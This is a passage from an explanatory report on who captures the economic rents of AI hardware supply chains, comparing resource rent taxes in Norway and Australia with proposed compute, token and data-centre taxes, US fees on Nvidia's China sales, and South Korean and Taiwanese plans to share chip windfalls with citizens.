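The main supplier may later find a way out of a second-source arrangement. IBM insisted on a second source for the Intel processors in its first personal computers, and AMD got the right to make them. Intel then refused to share the design of its 386 processor, launched in 1985. AMD already knew how to make the earlier chips, but it did not sell its own version of the 386 until 1991, which left Intel without a direct competitor for about six years.

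### How long each position may last

The table gives rough estimates of how long, counting from late 2026, alternatives will take to push down what each supplier can charge. The estimates are based mainly on how long it takes to design a chip, build a factory or develop a new machine.

| Supplier's position | Likely duration | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity prices for memory | 1–3 years | New factories open as AI demand slows |
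| Nvidia's margin of about 75% | 2–5 years | TPUs and Trainium sell widely, and software runs easily on any chip |
| TSMC's hold on advanced packaging | 2–4 years | Intel packages more chips that TSMC has made |
| TSMC's lead in fabrication | 5–10 years | TSMC stumbles on a new process, or a large customer commits to Intel or Samsung |
| ASML's EUV monopoly outside China | 10–15 years | X-ray lithography works in volume, or China exports its machines |

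Nvidia's margin could fall even while it keeps most of its sales. Lundy expects it to lose only about 10 percentage points of market share over a year. But Nvidia may have to cut prices to keep customers who could leave.

AI could shorten Nvidia's advantage more than TSMC's or ASML's. Amazon already uses AI agents in chip design, and similar agents could adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on others. If they cut the cost of the design programme in the earlier example from $2 billion a year to $500 million, the annual spending with Nvidia needed to justify a customer's own chip would fall from $7 billion to $1.75 billion. Many more companies could then afford to design one, but they would still have to wait for capacity at the same few factories.

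## Governments as claimants: resource rent taxes and their AI counterparts

A government can tax the chip factories in its country or block their exports, no matter who designed the chips. Governments have decades of experience charging for other scarce inputs. In most countries the state owns the oil and minerals underground and has to decide how much of their value to take without driving away the companies that extract them.

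### Ways to charge for oil

The simplest charge is a royalty, a percentage of the value of output regardless of production costs. The Brown tax, which the economist E. Cary Brown described in 1948, makes the state a silent partner. At a rate of 40 percent, the state pays 40 percent of every cost as the company incurs it and takes 40 percent of every receipt. In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a *resource rent tax*, under which the state does not pay for failures. The company owes nothing until it has recovered its costs plus a threshold rate of return, and then pays a fixed share of what it earns above that.

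Suppose two projects each cost 100, including a normal return on the investment.

| | Project earning 105 | Project earning 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 5 | 100 |
| 10% royalty | Takes 10.5, leaving a loss of 5.5 | Takes 20, leaving 80 |
| 40% tax on profit | Takes 2, leaving 3 | Takes 40, leaving 60 |

Under the royalty, the company abandons the poorer project and the state collects nothing from it. The profit tax leaves both projects worth building and collects more from the richer one. A 40 percent Brown tax has the same net result. The state puts 40 into each project and receives 42 from the poorer one and 80 from the richer one, for net revenue of 2 and 40.

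How a tax treats losses matters more when a project is risky. Suppose a project that costs 100 has an even chance of bringing in 50 or 160, for an average profit of 5. Under the Brown tax, the company keeps 60 percent of that average, or 3. If the state taxes the gain but ignores the loss, the company either makes 36 or loses 50, an average loss of 7, so it doesn't invest. Garnaut and Clunies Ross would let the company carry its losses forward with interest, but this helps only if the project eventually earns enough to use them.

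Royalties have practical advantages. The state collects them from the first barrel and needs to know only the price and the quantity. It can vary the rate with price and production volume, as Alberta does. Nassios (2026), in *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation*, cites an argument by Ergas and Pincus that royalties do better than economists usually assume when foreigners own the projects, because the foreign owners bear much of the cost.

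### Norway and Australia

Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, combining the ordinary 22 percent company tax with a 56 percent special tax. Companies still invest because the special tax works much like a Brown tax. They deduct their investment immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The state also owns shares in oil and gas fields and a majority of the oil company Equinor, so it can see for itself what projects cost and earn.

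Australia introduced a 40 percent Petroleum Resource Rent Tax in 1987, based on Garnaut and Clunies Ross's principle. The tax has collected little from the country's huge exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG). According to Nassios, Australia collected about 15 percent of its oil and gas companies' gross operating surplus (income after wages and purchased inputs but before capital costs) in 2022–23, mostly through ordinary company tax, while Norway collected about 48 percent. The Norwegian figure is a rough estimate. Low operating margins can't explain the gap, because the surplus was 73 percent of output in Australia and 79 percent in Norway. At the height of the price spike that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Australia's petroleum tax raised about A$2.3 billion, or 13 percent of Nassios's estimate of the resource rents.

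One reason is that the tax covers only extraction. The same companies usually own the wells and the plant that liquefies the gas, so the gas has no market price at the point where the tax applies. Companies have to calculate a transfer price, the price one part of a business charges another. Its lower limit is the cost of extraction plus a return, and its upper limit is the export price minus the costs of liquefaction and shipping. If LNG sells for $12 a unit, extraction costs $3, and liquefaction and shipping cost $5, the limits are $3 and $7. Splitting the $4 profit equally gives a transfer price of $5, so the tax applies to only $2 of the profit. The actual prices are confidential, and Nassios can't measure how much revenue the government loses this way.

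The other reason is how the tax treats past spending. In Nassios's example, a company spends A$10 billion at the start of a ten-year construction period. Its unused deductions grow by 10 percent a year, reaching A$25.9 billion when construction ends. If the wells then bring in A$3 billion a year and the company spends nothing more, it first pays the tax in its 17th year of production. If the deductions grew by only 6 percent a year, it would pay in the eighth. The longer delay is reasonable if investors need a 10 percent return, since they haven't earned it until then, but it costs the public money if they would have invested for less. Companies also keep drilling new wells, which create new deductions.

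A recent reform limits deductions to 90 percent of an LNG project's taxable receipts each year once production reaches a set stage. In the example, this would raise A$120 million a year, but the company can still use the remaining deductions later. Nassios concludes that a higher tax rate would do little without a better tax base. Taxing the cash flow of the whole project, including liquefaction, would make the transfer price unnecessary.

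Australia's attempt to tax mining in a similar way failed faster. In May 2010 the government proposed a 40 percent tax on mining profits above a threshold return. Mining companies advertised heavily against it, and in June the governing party replaced Prime Minister Kevin Rudd. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker tax with the three largest miners. It covered only coal and iron ore, gave companies credit for royalties they paid to the states, and let them deduct the market value of mines they already owned. The government had budgeted for about A$3 billion in the first year but collected roughly A$200 million. Parliament repealed the tax in 2014.

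### What carries over to AI

An oil company can't move Norway's oil abroad to avoid the country's tax on it, but an AI company can build its next data centre in another country and transfer patents to a foreign subsidiary by contract. Some governments tax income from inventions lightly for this reason. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, taxes qualifying profits from innovation at 9 percent, compared with an ordinary top rate of 25.8 percent.

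Much of the profit from chips is also a return on past research. If ASML had spent €1 billion on EUV 25 years ago and carried the cost forward at 10 percent a year, it would now have a deduction of €10.8 billion. A new tax that refused this deduction would take quasi-rent, and companies considering the next long project would expect the same treatment. If the tax allowed the deduction, it might collect as little as Australia's mining tax did. Governments cannot easily commit to leaving future profits alone, and *Taxing the Rent of Non‑Renewable Resource Sectors*, an OECD working paper, lists this problem among the obstacles to taxing resource rents.

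Transfer prices would be a problem wherever one company owns several stages. Google designs chips, runs them in its data centres and uses them for its models. A tax on the chip stage alone would need a price for the chips Google supplies to itself, although its sales to outsiders now provide some evidence of that price. Nvidia would be easier to tax because it sells most of its processors to other companies.

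The most suitable things to tax are those that can't move and that earn mostly rent. According to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax rents from fixed factors such as unimproved land, spectrum rights and unique datasets, but not the normal return to capital. Unique datasets are less suitable than land because their owners can sometimes move them and may have paid to create them.

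| Part of the AI business | Can it move? | How much of its income is rent? |
|---|---|---|
| Land with a large grid connection | No | Most, apart from spending on permits and studies |
| Existing power stations | No | A large part during a shortage |
| Finished data centres | The processors can | Little, since most is quasi-rent |
| Leading-edge chip factories | Only over many years | Some, especially during a shortage |
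| Chip designs and patents | Yes, on paper | Some, mixed with returns on research |

Customers mostly stay put too. A government can therefore tax AI services where people buy them, even if the data centre is abroad.

### Compute and token taxes

A compute tax is a charge on processors or on the hours they run. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may erode the taxes on labour and consumption that governments rely on. But Korinek expects a compute tax to raise little revenue, and the paper compares taxing computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services that consumers buy and to exempt purchases by businesses.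 When summarising the work, Korinek disclosed holding an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

Albrecht relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax final goods, not inputs, so that firms keep using the cheapest methods. Taxes on inputs can also accumulate when several sales in a supply chain are taxed. Suppose a model developer sells €100 of AI to an application company, which sells its own service for €150. A 5 percent tax on each sale takes a total of €12.50, or 8.3 percent of the final price. Albrecht adds that legislators would struggle to define taxable computing without including video games, and that training could move to Canada or the Gulf states.

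The result assumes either that firms earn no pure profit or that the government can tax such profit fully. If a government can't tax a chip supplier's rents directly, a tax on its product may be a reasonable substitute. During a shortage, the owner of the processors pays the tax out of scarcity rent. If the number of processors is fixed for a year and customers will pay $2.70 an hour for an H100, a tax of 27 cents leaves the price at $2.70 and the owner receives $2.43. The tax would discourage new capacity only if investors expected it to last beyond the shortage.

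A stronger objection is that a tax on data centre spending would raise useful revenue, but far too little to replace lost wages on a large scale. The largest American cloud companies are expected to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If they didn't cut their spending, a 10 percent tax on all of it would raise $70 billion, or about $17 a month for each American resident.

A government may also want to slow AI down. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that this goal conflicts with raising revenue. Suppose customers spend $100 on computing, and a tax then doubles its price. If the elasticity of demand is 0.2, use falls by 13 percent and the tax raises $87. If the elasticity is 1, use halves and the tax raises $50. If it is 2, use falls by 75 percent and the tax raises $25. A government can get some of each, but the more the tax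 reduces use, the less revenue it raises.

A token tax would apply when somebody uses a finished model. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for collecting it at the point of sale. Countries would capture value where people use AI, and could enforce the tax with existing tools for monitoring large-scale computing. This would suit a country with many AI users and few data centres. But a flat charge per token would burden low-value uses most, and a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own processors buys no tokens that could be taxed. If the government charged a percentage of the price and exempted businesses, the tax would be an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI, as Albrecht says of Korinek and Lockwood's version.

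Gordon and Patel think a windfall profits tax would do less harm to AI use, but that true windfalls are hard to capture and may be years away. They would rather strengthen taxes on capital income generally, including those on corporate profits and capital gains. Albrecht disagrees, arguing that when investment can easily go elsewhere, a tax on capital drives it away and lowers workers' wages. That argument is strongest for the normal return on data centres and weakest for rent on land or existing power stations, which can't be moved.

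### Charging data centres, data and land

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's tax-writing committee, wants to tax data centres directly. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would tax their operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit percentage rate. Equipment in use before 2024 would reduce the charge for all but the largest operators. Wyden wants spending of the revenue to prioritise people harmed by AI's economic effects.

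The tax would have the same weakness as a royalty. It would be charged on revenue, so it would take a larger share of profit when margins are thin. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. At an assumed rate of 3 percent, it would pay $360 million on annual revenue of $12 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. On revenue of $8.8 billion, it would pay $264 million, or 88 percent of its profit.

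The staff suggest a simpler way than Australia's to handle integrated companies. A cloud company that uses its own data centre has no receipts to report, so the government would set minimum receipts equal to the centre's costs plus a profit margin. With a 20 percent margin, the model data centre would have receipts of $10.2 billion and owe $306 million. The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It could also apply to any centre that does over half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The minimum would make avoidance harder, but it does not reflect what the computing is worth.

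The staff would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of new data-centre equipment at once. This would move away from a rent tax, because immediate deduction lets Norway charge a high rate without discouraging investment. But American companies can often deduct interest as well, so the present rules can subsidise a data centre built with borrowed money.

Some American states charge severance taxes when companies extract oil, gas or minerals. In *Data Extraction Taxes*, Appleby (2026) proposes adapting these taxes to companies that collect and profit from users' data. A state that charged $2 per user each year would receive $20 million a year from a platform with 10 million users there. If the tax depended on where users lived, the platform couldn't avoid it by moving its servers. But copying data doesn't use it up as pumping oil does, so a state can't justify the tax as payment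 for a lost resource. A flat charge would also tax valuable and worthless records equally. Appleby examines the limits the US Constitution places on such a tax and the risk that federal law would override it.

Charges on land come closest to the theory. Prosper Australia, which wants governments to charge for approving data centres, estimates that Australia gives away about A$11 billion of development rights of all kinds each year. Suppose a site is worth $20 million as farmland and $250 million once it has approval. A charge of half the increase would raise $115 million and leave the landowner with the other half. The developer has no reason to pay more for the site than before, so the charge shouldn't reduce building. But it is a single payment, equivalent at a 10 percent cost of capital to $11.5 million a year, or 0.14 percent of the model data centre's costs.

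A site with a rare grid connection could pay much more. If it earned the full $472 million a year in extra rent possible in the earlier example, a tax of half that rent would raise $236 million. Governments often give up tax revenue to attract investment, and many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A state has little need to offer such breaks for a site that developers are already competing to buy.

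### Washington's share of Nvidia's sales to China

The US government has claimed AI revenue more directly, by charging Nvidia for permission to sell chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. It allowed sales again that summer, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. An official cited by Export Compliance Daily (2025) said the payment did not appear in the export licences.

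In December 2025 President Trump extended the idea to the more powerful H200, at 25 percent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang later told lawmakers that Trump had first demanded 50 percent and Huang had offered 15 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). If a processor sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a 25 percent charge leaves Nvidia $50 of gross profit, and a 50 percent charge leaves $25. Nvidia would otherwise have sold almost nothing in China, so it had good reason to accept, unless it could use the same factory capacity to supply other customers at a similar price without the charge.

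The 25 percent charge is an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test each chip before it goes to China. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips and pay the tariff. The proclamation that created the tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

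Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises three doubts about this arrangement:

- The president may adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips enter the country mainly so that they can leave it.
- The law on export controls forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for a licence.
- The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

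Defenders can answer that the tariff applies on import and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Lawfare calls the charge illegal. The courts may never rule on it, because a chip company that won such a case could lose its licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked only for access to company records.

The arrangement had produced little revenue for the government by late 2026. In July an American official said that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to October before it stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At 25 percent of the sale price, the government's share would be $600 million, or 0.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue for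 the quarter. The government may have received less if customs officers used a lower import value.

Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, but China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, and about 600,000 were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, pending China's permission. A sale needs the consent of both governments, so neither can be sure of collecting revenue from it.

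Trump has also said he considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. A stake would give the public part of the company's profit, as Norway's shareholding in Equinor does. But the government would capture rent only if it paid less than the shares were worth, which is also true of Nvidia's own stakes in the labs.

### Could smaller countries do the same?

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea host suppliers at least as hard to replace as Nvidia. Most countries have no constitutional ban on export taxes, and world trade rules generally allow them. Fortune (2025) cites International Monetary Fund research showing that export taxes supplied 10 to 40 percent of government tax revenue in several countries in the 1960s and 1970s, including Malaya, Nigeria and Thailand.

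ASML looks like the best target for an export tax. It charges less than its customers would pay, so a modest tax need not reduce its sales during the shortage. A 10 percent tax on 65 EUV machines at $195 million each would raise about $1.3 billion a year. Chipmakers would probably pay most of it, although the tax would leave ASML less room to raise its own prices.

The Dutch government couldn't impose this tax alone, because the European Union controls its members' customs duties and trade policy. ASML also depends on German mirrors and American light sources, so Germany and the United States could block the machines or demand their own share. If each government set its charge separately, the total would be higher than if they set it jointly, as with the prices of copper and zinc in Cournot's model. ASML can also threaten to expand elsewhere. When it raised that possibility in 2024, the Dutch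 government committed €2.5 billion to housing, transport, training and electricity supply around the company's home region.

Taiwan could collect about $2.3 billion a quarter from a 5 percent charge on TSMC's sales. But American companies such as Nvidia and Apple would pay much of it, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and political support. South Korea's memory makers compete with the American company Micron. Micron has little spare capacity during the shortage, but a lasting Korean tax would help it win customers later.

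Governments have used such chokepoints more often to cut off supplies than to earn money, as with the restrictions on EUV machines for China and gallium for the United States. Retaliation can be quick. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

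Charging for exports can also conflict with controlling them for security. A 25 percent fee doesn't make a dangerous machine safer to sell, and a government that relies on the revenue has a reason to approve the sale. An export tax on sales to allies avoids that conflict. The Netherlands, Germany and the United States could in principle set a joint tax on EUV machines and divide the proceeds, much as patent owners do in a patent pool. But American chip buyers would bear much of the cost, so the United States would have little reason to agree unless it received a large share.

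## Who would gain if suppliers took a larger share

A government that taxes ASML's machines takes money that would otherwise go to ASML's shareholders, its customers or the people who use AI. Which group deserves the money most is partly a matter of values, but it is possible to work out which would get it. In most industries, users have received nearly all the value of new technology.

### How much of a technology's value sellers keep

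In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent of the social value of their advances between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth in American business with profits above the normal return on capital. By his estimate, innovators collected about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. If an invention saves $100 a year forever, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on. At an assumed discount rate of 9 percent, those payments are worth 2.2 percent of the total savings.

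Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes many ideas nobody could patent. Genetically modified seed is closer to AI hardware, because a few companies sold a protected product that customers bought again every year. Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson (2000), in *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation*, studied Bt cotton, which produces a protein that kills certain insects. They estimated how much the seed raised harvests and saved on pest control, calculated how far the extra supply lowered the price of cotton, and added the seed sellers' monopoly profit. The first two rows of the table show the results for two years, from Traxler and Falck-Zepeda's *Introduction Of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*.

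The third row comes from a similar model that GianCarlo Moschini, Harvey Lapan and Andrei Sobolevsky published in 2000. The last row comes from *Valuing Product Innovation* (Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry, 2019), which used records of the seed that thousands of farmers bought each year and what they paid. It estimated what the modified traits were worth to farmers from these choices, then simulated a market without those traits.

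| Crop and period | Annual gain | Seed and technology firms | American farmers | Consumers and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton, 1996 | $240m | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| Bt cotton, 1997 | $190m | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, 1999 | $804m | 45% | 20% | 36% |
| Modified corn and soybeans, 2007–2011 | $5.18bn | 56% | 44% | Not counted |

The first three rows depend heavily on assumptions. In Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson's study of soybeans in 1997, American farmers' share of the gain was 77 percent if they responded little to the crop's price and 29 percent if they responded strongly. The last row has better evidence, but it leaves out shoppers' savings on food and counts the seed companies' extra revenue before subtracting their research costs. Farmers in other countries lost $21.6 million from Bt cotton in 1996 because cotton prices fell and most of them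 didn't have the new seed.

Ciliberto and colleagues also found that seed companies gained more from corn and farmers more from soybeans. Farmers already had to buy new hybrid corn seed every year, but they could save soybeans from one harvest and plant them the next year. Seed companies used patents and contracts to stop this replanting. AI developers can't produce new processors from old ones, but they can keep using the old ones.

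AI suppliers might keep much more than Nordhaus's 2 percent if competitors caught up slowly. A supplier that collected half the gain at first and lost 5 percent of its share each year would keep 32 percent of the total value. ASML's share could plausibly decline that slowly, but it is less likely to start that high because ASML has to divide the gain with Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers and the labs.

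AI could also break the usual link between cheaper goods and higher living standards. Most people have benefited from new technology because their wages bought more. If AI replaces much of their work, cheap AI services may not make up for their lost wages, and it will matter more who owns the companies that profit.

### Where an extra dollar of profit goes

Foreign investors held roughly 70 percent of TSMC in 2025 and about half of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC through its National Development Fund, and South Korea's public pension fund owns 7 or 8 percent each of Samsung and SK Hynix. American asset managers such as BlackRock are among the largest shareholders of both Nvidia and ASML, though they invest on behalf of savers in many countries.

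The table shows how an extra dollar of operating profit is divided. It uses tax rates of 21 percent for Nvidia, 17 for ASML, 20 for TSMC and 27.5 for SK Hynix, and assumes that foreigners own 20, 95, 70 and 50 percent of their shares, respectively. The bonuses are based on SK Hynix's agreement to give employees 10 percent of its operating profit and on the bonuses TSMC paid for 2024, which were about 12 percent of its net profit. Shareholders' portions include any money the company keeps to invest.

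| Recipient (cents) | Nvidia | ASML | TSMC | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, through profit-linked bonuses | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Governments, through corporate tax | 21 | 17 | 18 | 25 |
| Shareholders in the home country | 63 | 4 | 22 | 33 |
| Shareholders abroad | 16 | 79 | 51 | 33 |

The United States would keep about 84 cents of each extra dollar that went to Nvidia, but the Netherlands would keep only about 21 cents of each extra dollar that went to ASML. Taxes on dividends and employees' pay would change these figures somewhat. The Dutch economy benefits from ASML mainly in ways other than its profits. Dylan notes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that the company spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union, and thinks it could charge much higher margins. But a higher price wouldn't by itself lead ASML to buy more parts,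 so a Dutch government that cares about local income should prefer ASML to build more machines rather than charge more for each one.

The gains would be very uneven even within a country. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all household-held shares and mutual funds. Pension funds spread the gains more widely, and many people own AI suppliers without having chosen them. Frost and colleagues find that the largest AI companies made up 30 to 40 percent of the stock market in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025.

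Bonuses can make a few employees rich. SK Hynix earned about 47 trillion won in operating profit in 2025. Ten percent of that, divided among roughly 33,000 employees, is about 140 million won each, or nearly $100,000.

A company that already has more cash than it can use may spend little of any extra profit on research. In fiscal year 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and $33.7 billion on buying back shares. Another dollar of profit would probably have gone to shareholders. Memory makers need cash more because their factories are so expensive.

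If a frontier lab kept the dollar instead, suppliers might soon get much of it anyway. Anthropic has been spending about half its revenue on computing, so a lab with more money would probably buy more computing. A lab that makes a loss also pays little corporate tax. However, the owners who benefit would be different. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owned about 26 percent of the company, so part of any eventual profit should go to charity.

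If users kept the dollar through lower prices, it would spread across many more people and countries. Ten billion dollars divided among a billion users is only $10 each, but the money would reach people who own no shares. Heavy users would gain the most, and a company that uses AI might keep the savings as profit instead of cutting its own prices. Even so, AI use is probably much less concentrated than share ownership.

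### Sharing the chip boom with citizens

South Korea has been debating how to share its chipmakers' profits since at least June 2026. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung and other policymakers suggested using excess corporate gains to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms. *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) reports that calls to share profits continued even after Samsung and SK Group committed 4,755 trillion won ($3.05 trillion) to semiconductors and AI infrastructure.

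Jung (2026), in *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them*, points out that these calls lacked clear rules on which profits were excessive. A resource rent tax would provide such a rule by setting a threshold return above which profits count as excessive. The South Korean government instead decided to set aside part of the extra revenue from existing taxes. Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects* describes a fund that would pay for large AI and semiconductor projects and help young people with housing, jobs and start-ups.

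By late 2026, Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling party, wanted to give some of the windfall directly to citizens as a "K-Bonus". Exports were booming, but household incomes, adjusted for inflation, had fallen 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that some analysts would take 20 percent of the fund's planned spending for 2027, enough for about 150,000 won ($114) per person. Rhie Sang-min, a researcher at the Fiscal Reform Institute, objected that the government is allowed to move that 20 percent only between existing programmes, so parliament would have to pass a supplementary budget. The opposition called the plan vote-buying and warned that it would add to inflation.

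The payment would be less than 1/900 of the SK Hynix bonus calculated above. It would also be made only once unless tax revenue stayed high. The fund has about 129 trillion won in reserves. If the government invested all of that and earned 4 percent a year after inflation, it could pay every citizen about 100,000 won each year indefinitely, but it could not then spend the reserves on anything else.

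Taiwan is closer to making a payment. President Lai Ching-te proposed giving everyone NT$10,000, at a total cost of NT$235.7 billion, and credited growth in AI-related industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026). The total is about US$7.4 billion, or slightly more than 25% of TSMC's third-quarter operating profit. Focus Taiwan's *Premier looks to issue NT$10,000 cash handout by Lunar New Year* (2026) reports that payments could begin in January if the legislature passes the budget by 5 January.

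The opposition Kuomintang wanted twice as much. On 20 November the legislature passed the party's bill for NT$20,000 per person by 50 votes to 46. The cabinet responded that the bill would cost about NT$471.4 billion and that the constitution forbids legislators from adding to the government's spending plans, according to 台灣好新聞's *國民黨突破「綠白合」 立院三讀「普發2萬元」* (2026). Opponents said the government would have to borrow NT$385.7 billion.

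In the debate, a ruling-party legislator said that tax revenue had risen by NT$849.9 billion in the first ten months of the year but that local governments would take more than half (報新聞, *普發現金2萬特別條例三讀 50票贊成46票反對*, 2026). The legislator complained that defence, health insurance and care for the elderly also had claims on the supposed AI dividend.

South Korea and Taiwan are sharing tax revenue, so they don't have to identify which profits are rent. The payments help only people who live where the suppliers are. A user in India or Brazil who pays more for AI because memory is expensive gets nothing back from either government. South Korea's labour minister has argued that AI's benefits "should not be concentrated only in a few countries and companies", but a national dividend spreads them only within one country.

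### Three long-run outcomes

Economists disagree about who would receive most of the income if AI could do nearly all human work. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo argues that labour's share of income would approach zero and that growth would depend on the supply of computing power. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that whatever is essential but hard to improve limits growth. If either argument is right, most income could go to the owners of physical inputs.

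The earlier input-substitution calculation shows how extreme this could become. In that example, a scarce input starts with 20 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the supply of everything else grows a hundredfold.

| Supply of the scarce input | Output (was 1) | Its share (was 20%) | Income of all other inputs (was 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 4.8 | 96% | 0.18 |
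| Grows tenfold | 35.7 | 71% | 10.2 |
| Grows a hundredfold | 100 | 20% | 80 |

In the first row, the owners of all other inputs earn less than a quarter of what they did before, although total output has almost quintupled. When the supply of those inputs had grown only tenfold, their owners still earned more than before. The owners of a bottleneck could therefore take only a larger share of the growth at first but leave the other owners poorer later. If the elasticity were 2, the fixed input's share would fall to about 2 percent.

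Computing capacity may not stay scarce for long, because companies can build more of it. If they do, and they compete with each other, only inputs whose supply can't expand will earn lasting rent.

In a second outcome, model developers take most of the income. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because developing a model is very expensive but serving another customer is cheap. Frost and colleagues discuss research by Martin Beraja and Francisco Buera on industries that begin with intense competition and end up with few firms. They also cite a warning by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj that control over complementary inputs could restrict entry.

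Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so its owner's income depends on how well other models can replace it. If the best model saves a business $100 a day and a free one saves it $90, the best model's developer can charge at most $10 a day. If the free model saves only $40, the developer can charge up to $60. AI that improves itself could widen the gap between models by letting the leading lab move ahead faster than rivals can copy its advances. Suppliers would still get part of the gain unless the lab could make its own chips or had several suppliers to choose from.

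In the third outcome, competition passes most of the value to users, as Nordhaus found for earlier technology. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, then multiplied the average, $98, by 82 million users and twelve months. The largest providers' American revenue from generative AI that year was only about $7 billion. Surveys like this can be unreliable, and labs' revenue has since grown enormously, but users clearly got most of the value in 2024.

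This outcome requires every important input to become either abundant or easy to replace. The last row of the table fits it if suppliers compete. The scarce input's share is still 20 percent, but that income mostly pays for producing the input. People without wages or savings would still need some other income to buy even very cheap AI.

AI that automates research could lead to any of these outcomes. It might design a light source that breaks ASML's monopoly, or algorithms that need far fewer chips. In the model, such advances would raise either the elasticity of substitution or the effective supply of the scarce input. But if ideas become abundant while factories still take years to build, chips, energy and land will be among the last things to remain scarce.

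Chips seem likely to stop being scarce before energy does, since more of their cost comes from knowledge. Data centres use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so a hundredfold increase in computing would need one and a half times the present supply unless chips became more efficient. Building that much generation would take a long time, and until then owners of existing power stations and land with grid connections could collect large rents.

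The outcomes could also follow one another. Suppliers that control physical bottlenecks already earn high profits, and research that removes one bottleneck will move the rent to the next. A shareholder in today's suppliers may therefore gain for a decade without a long-run claim on AI's income.

### What higher supplier prices cost

While capacity is fixed, a higher chip price mostly moves money between companies, because the same number of chips runs the same amount of AI. Once capacity can expand, high prices reduce use. If computing accounts for half the price of AI, a 20 percent increase in computing prices raises the price of AI by 10 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, use falls by about 13 percent. The least profitable uses stop first, and these may include uses by schools and small businesses in poorer countries.

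Users can lose more than the supplier gains. In the earlier example of a monopolist selling to competitive firms, customers paid €60 for a service whose other inputs cost €20, and the supplier earned €1,600. At a price of €20, customers would have bought 80 units instead of 40 and been €2,400 better off, so €800 of their loss went to nobody. People who think AI is spreading too fast may welcome lower use, but a supplier has no reason to choose the safest level of use.

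Supplier profit can make up for this loss if it pays for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose the monopoly's profit funds an invention that removes the €20 cost, and competition then lowers the price to zero. Customers would be €1,800 a year better off than if they had paid €20 all along. At a 5 percent discount rate, they gain overall if the monopoly lasts less than about 11 years. ASML spent longer than that developing EUV before volume production began, so a rule that ended every monopoly after 11 years might have prevented ASML from building the machine.

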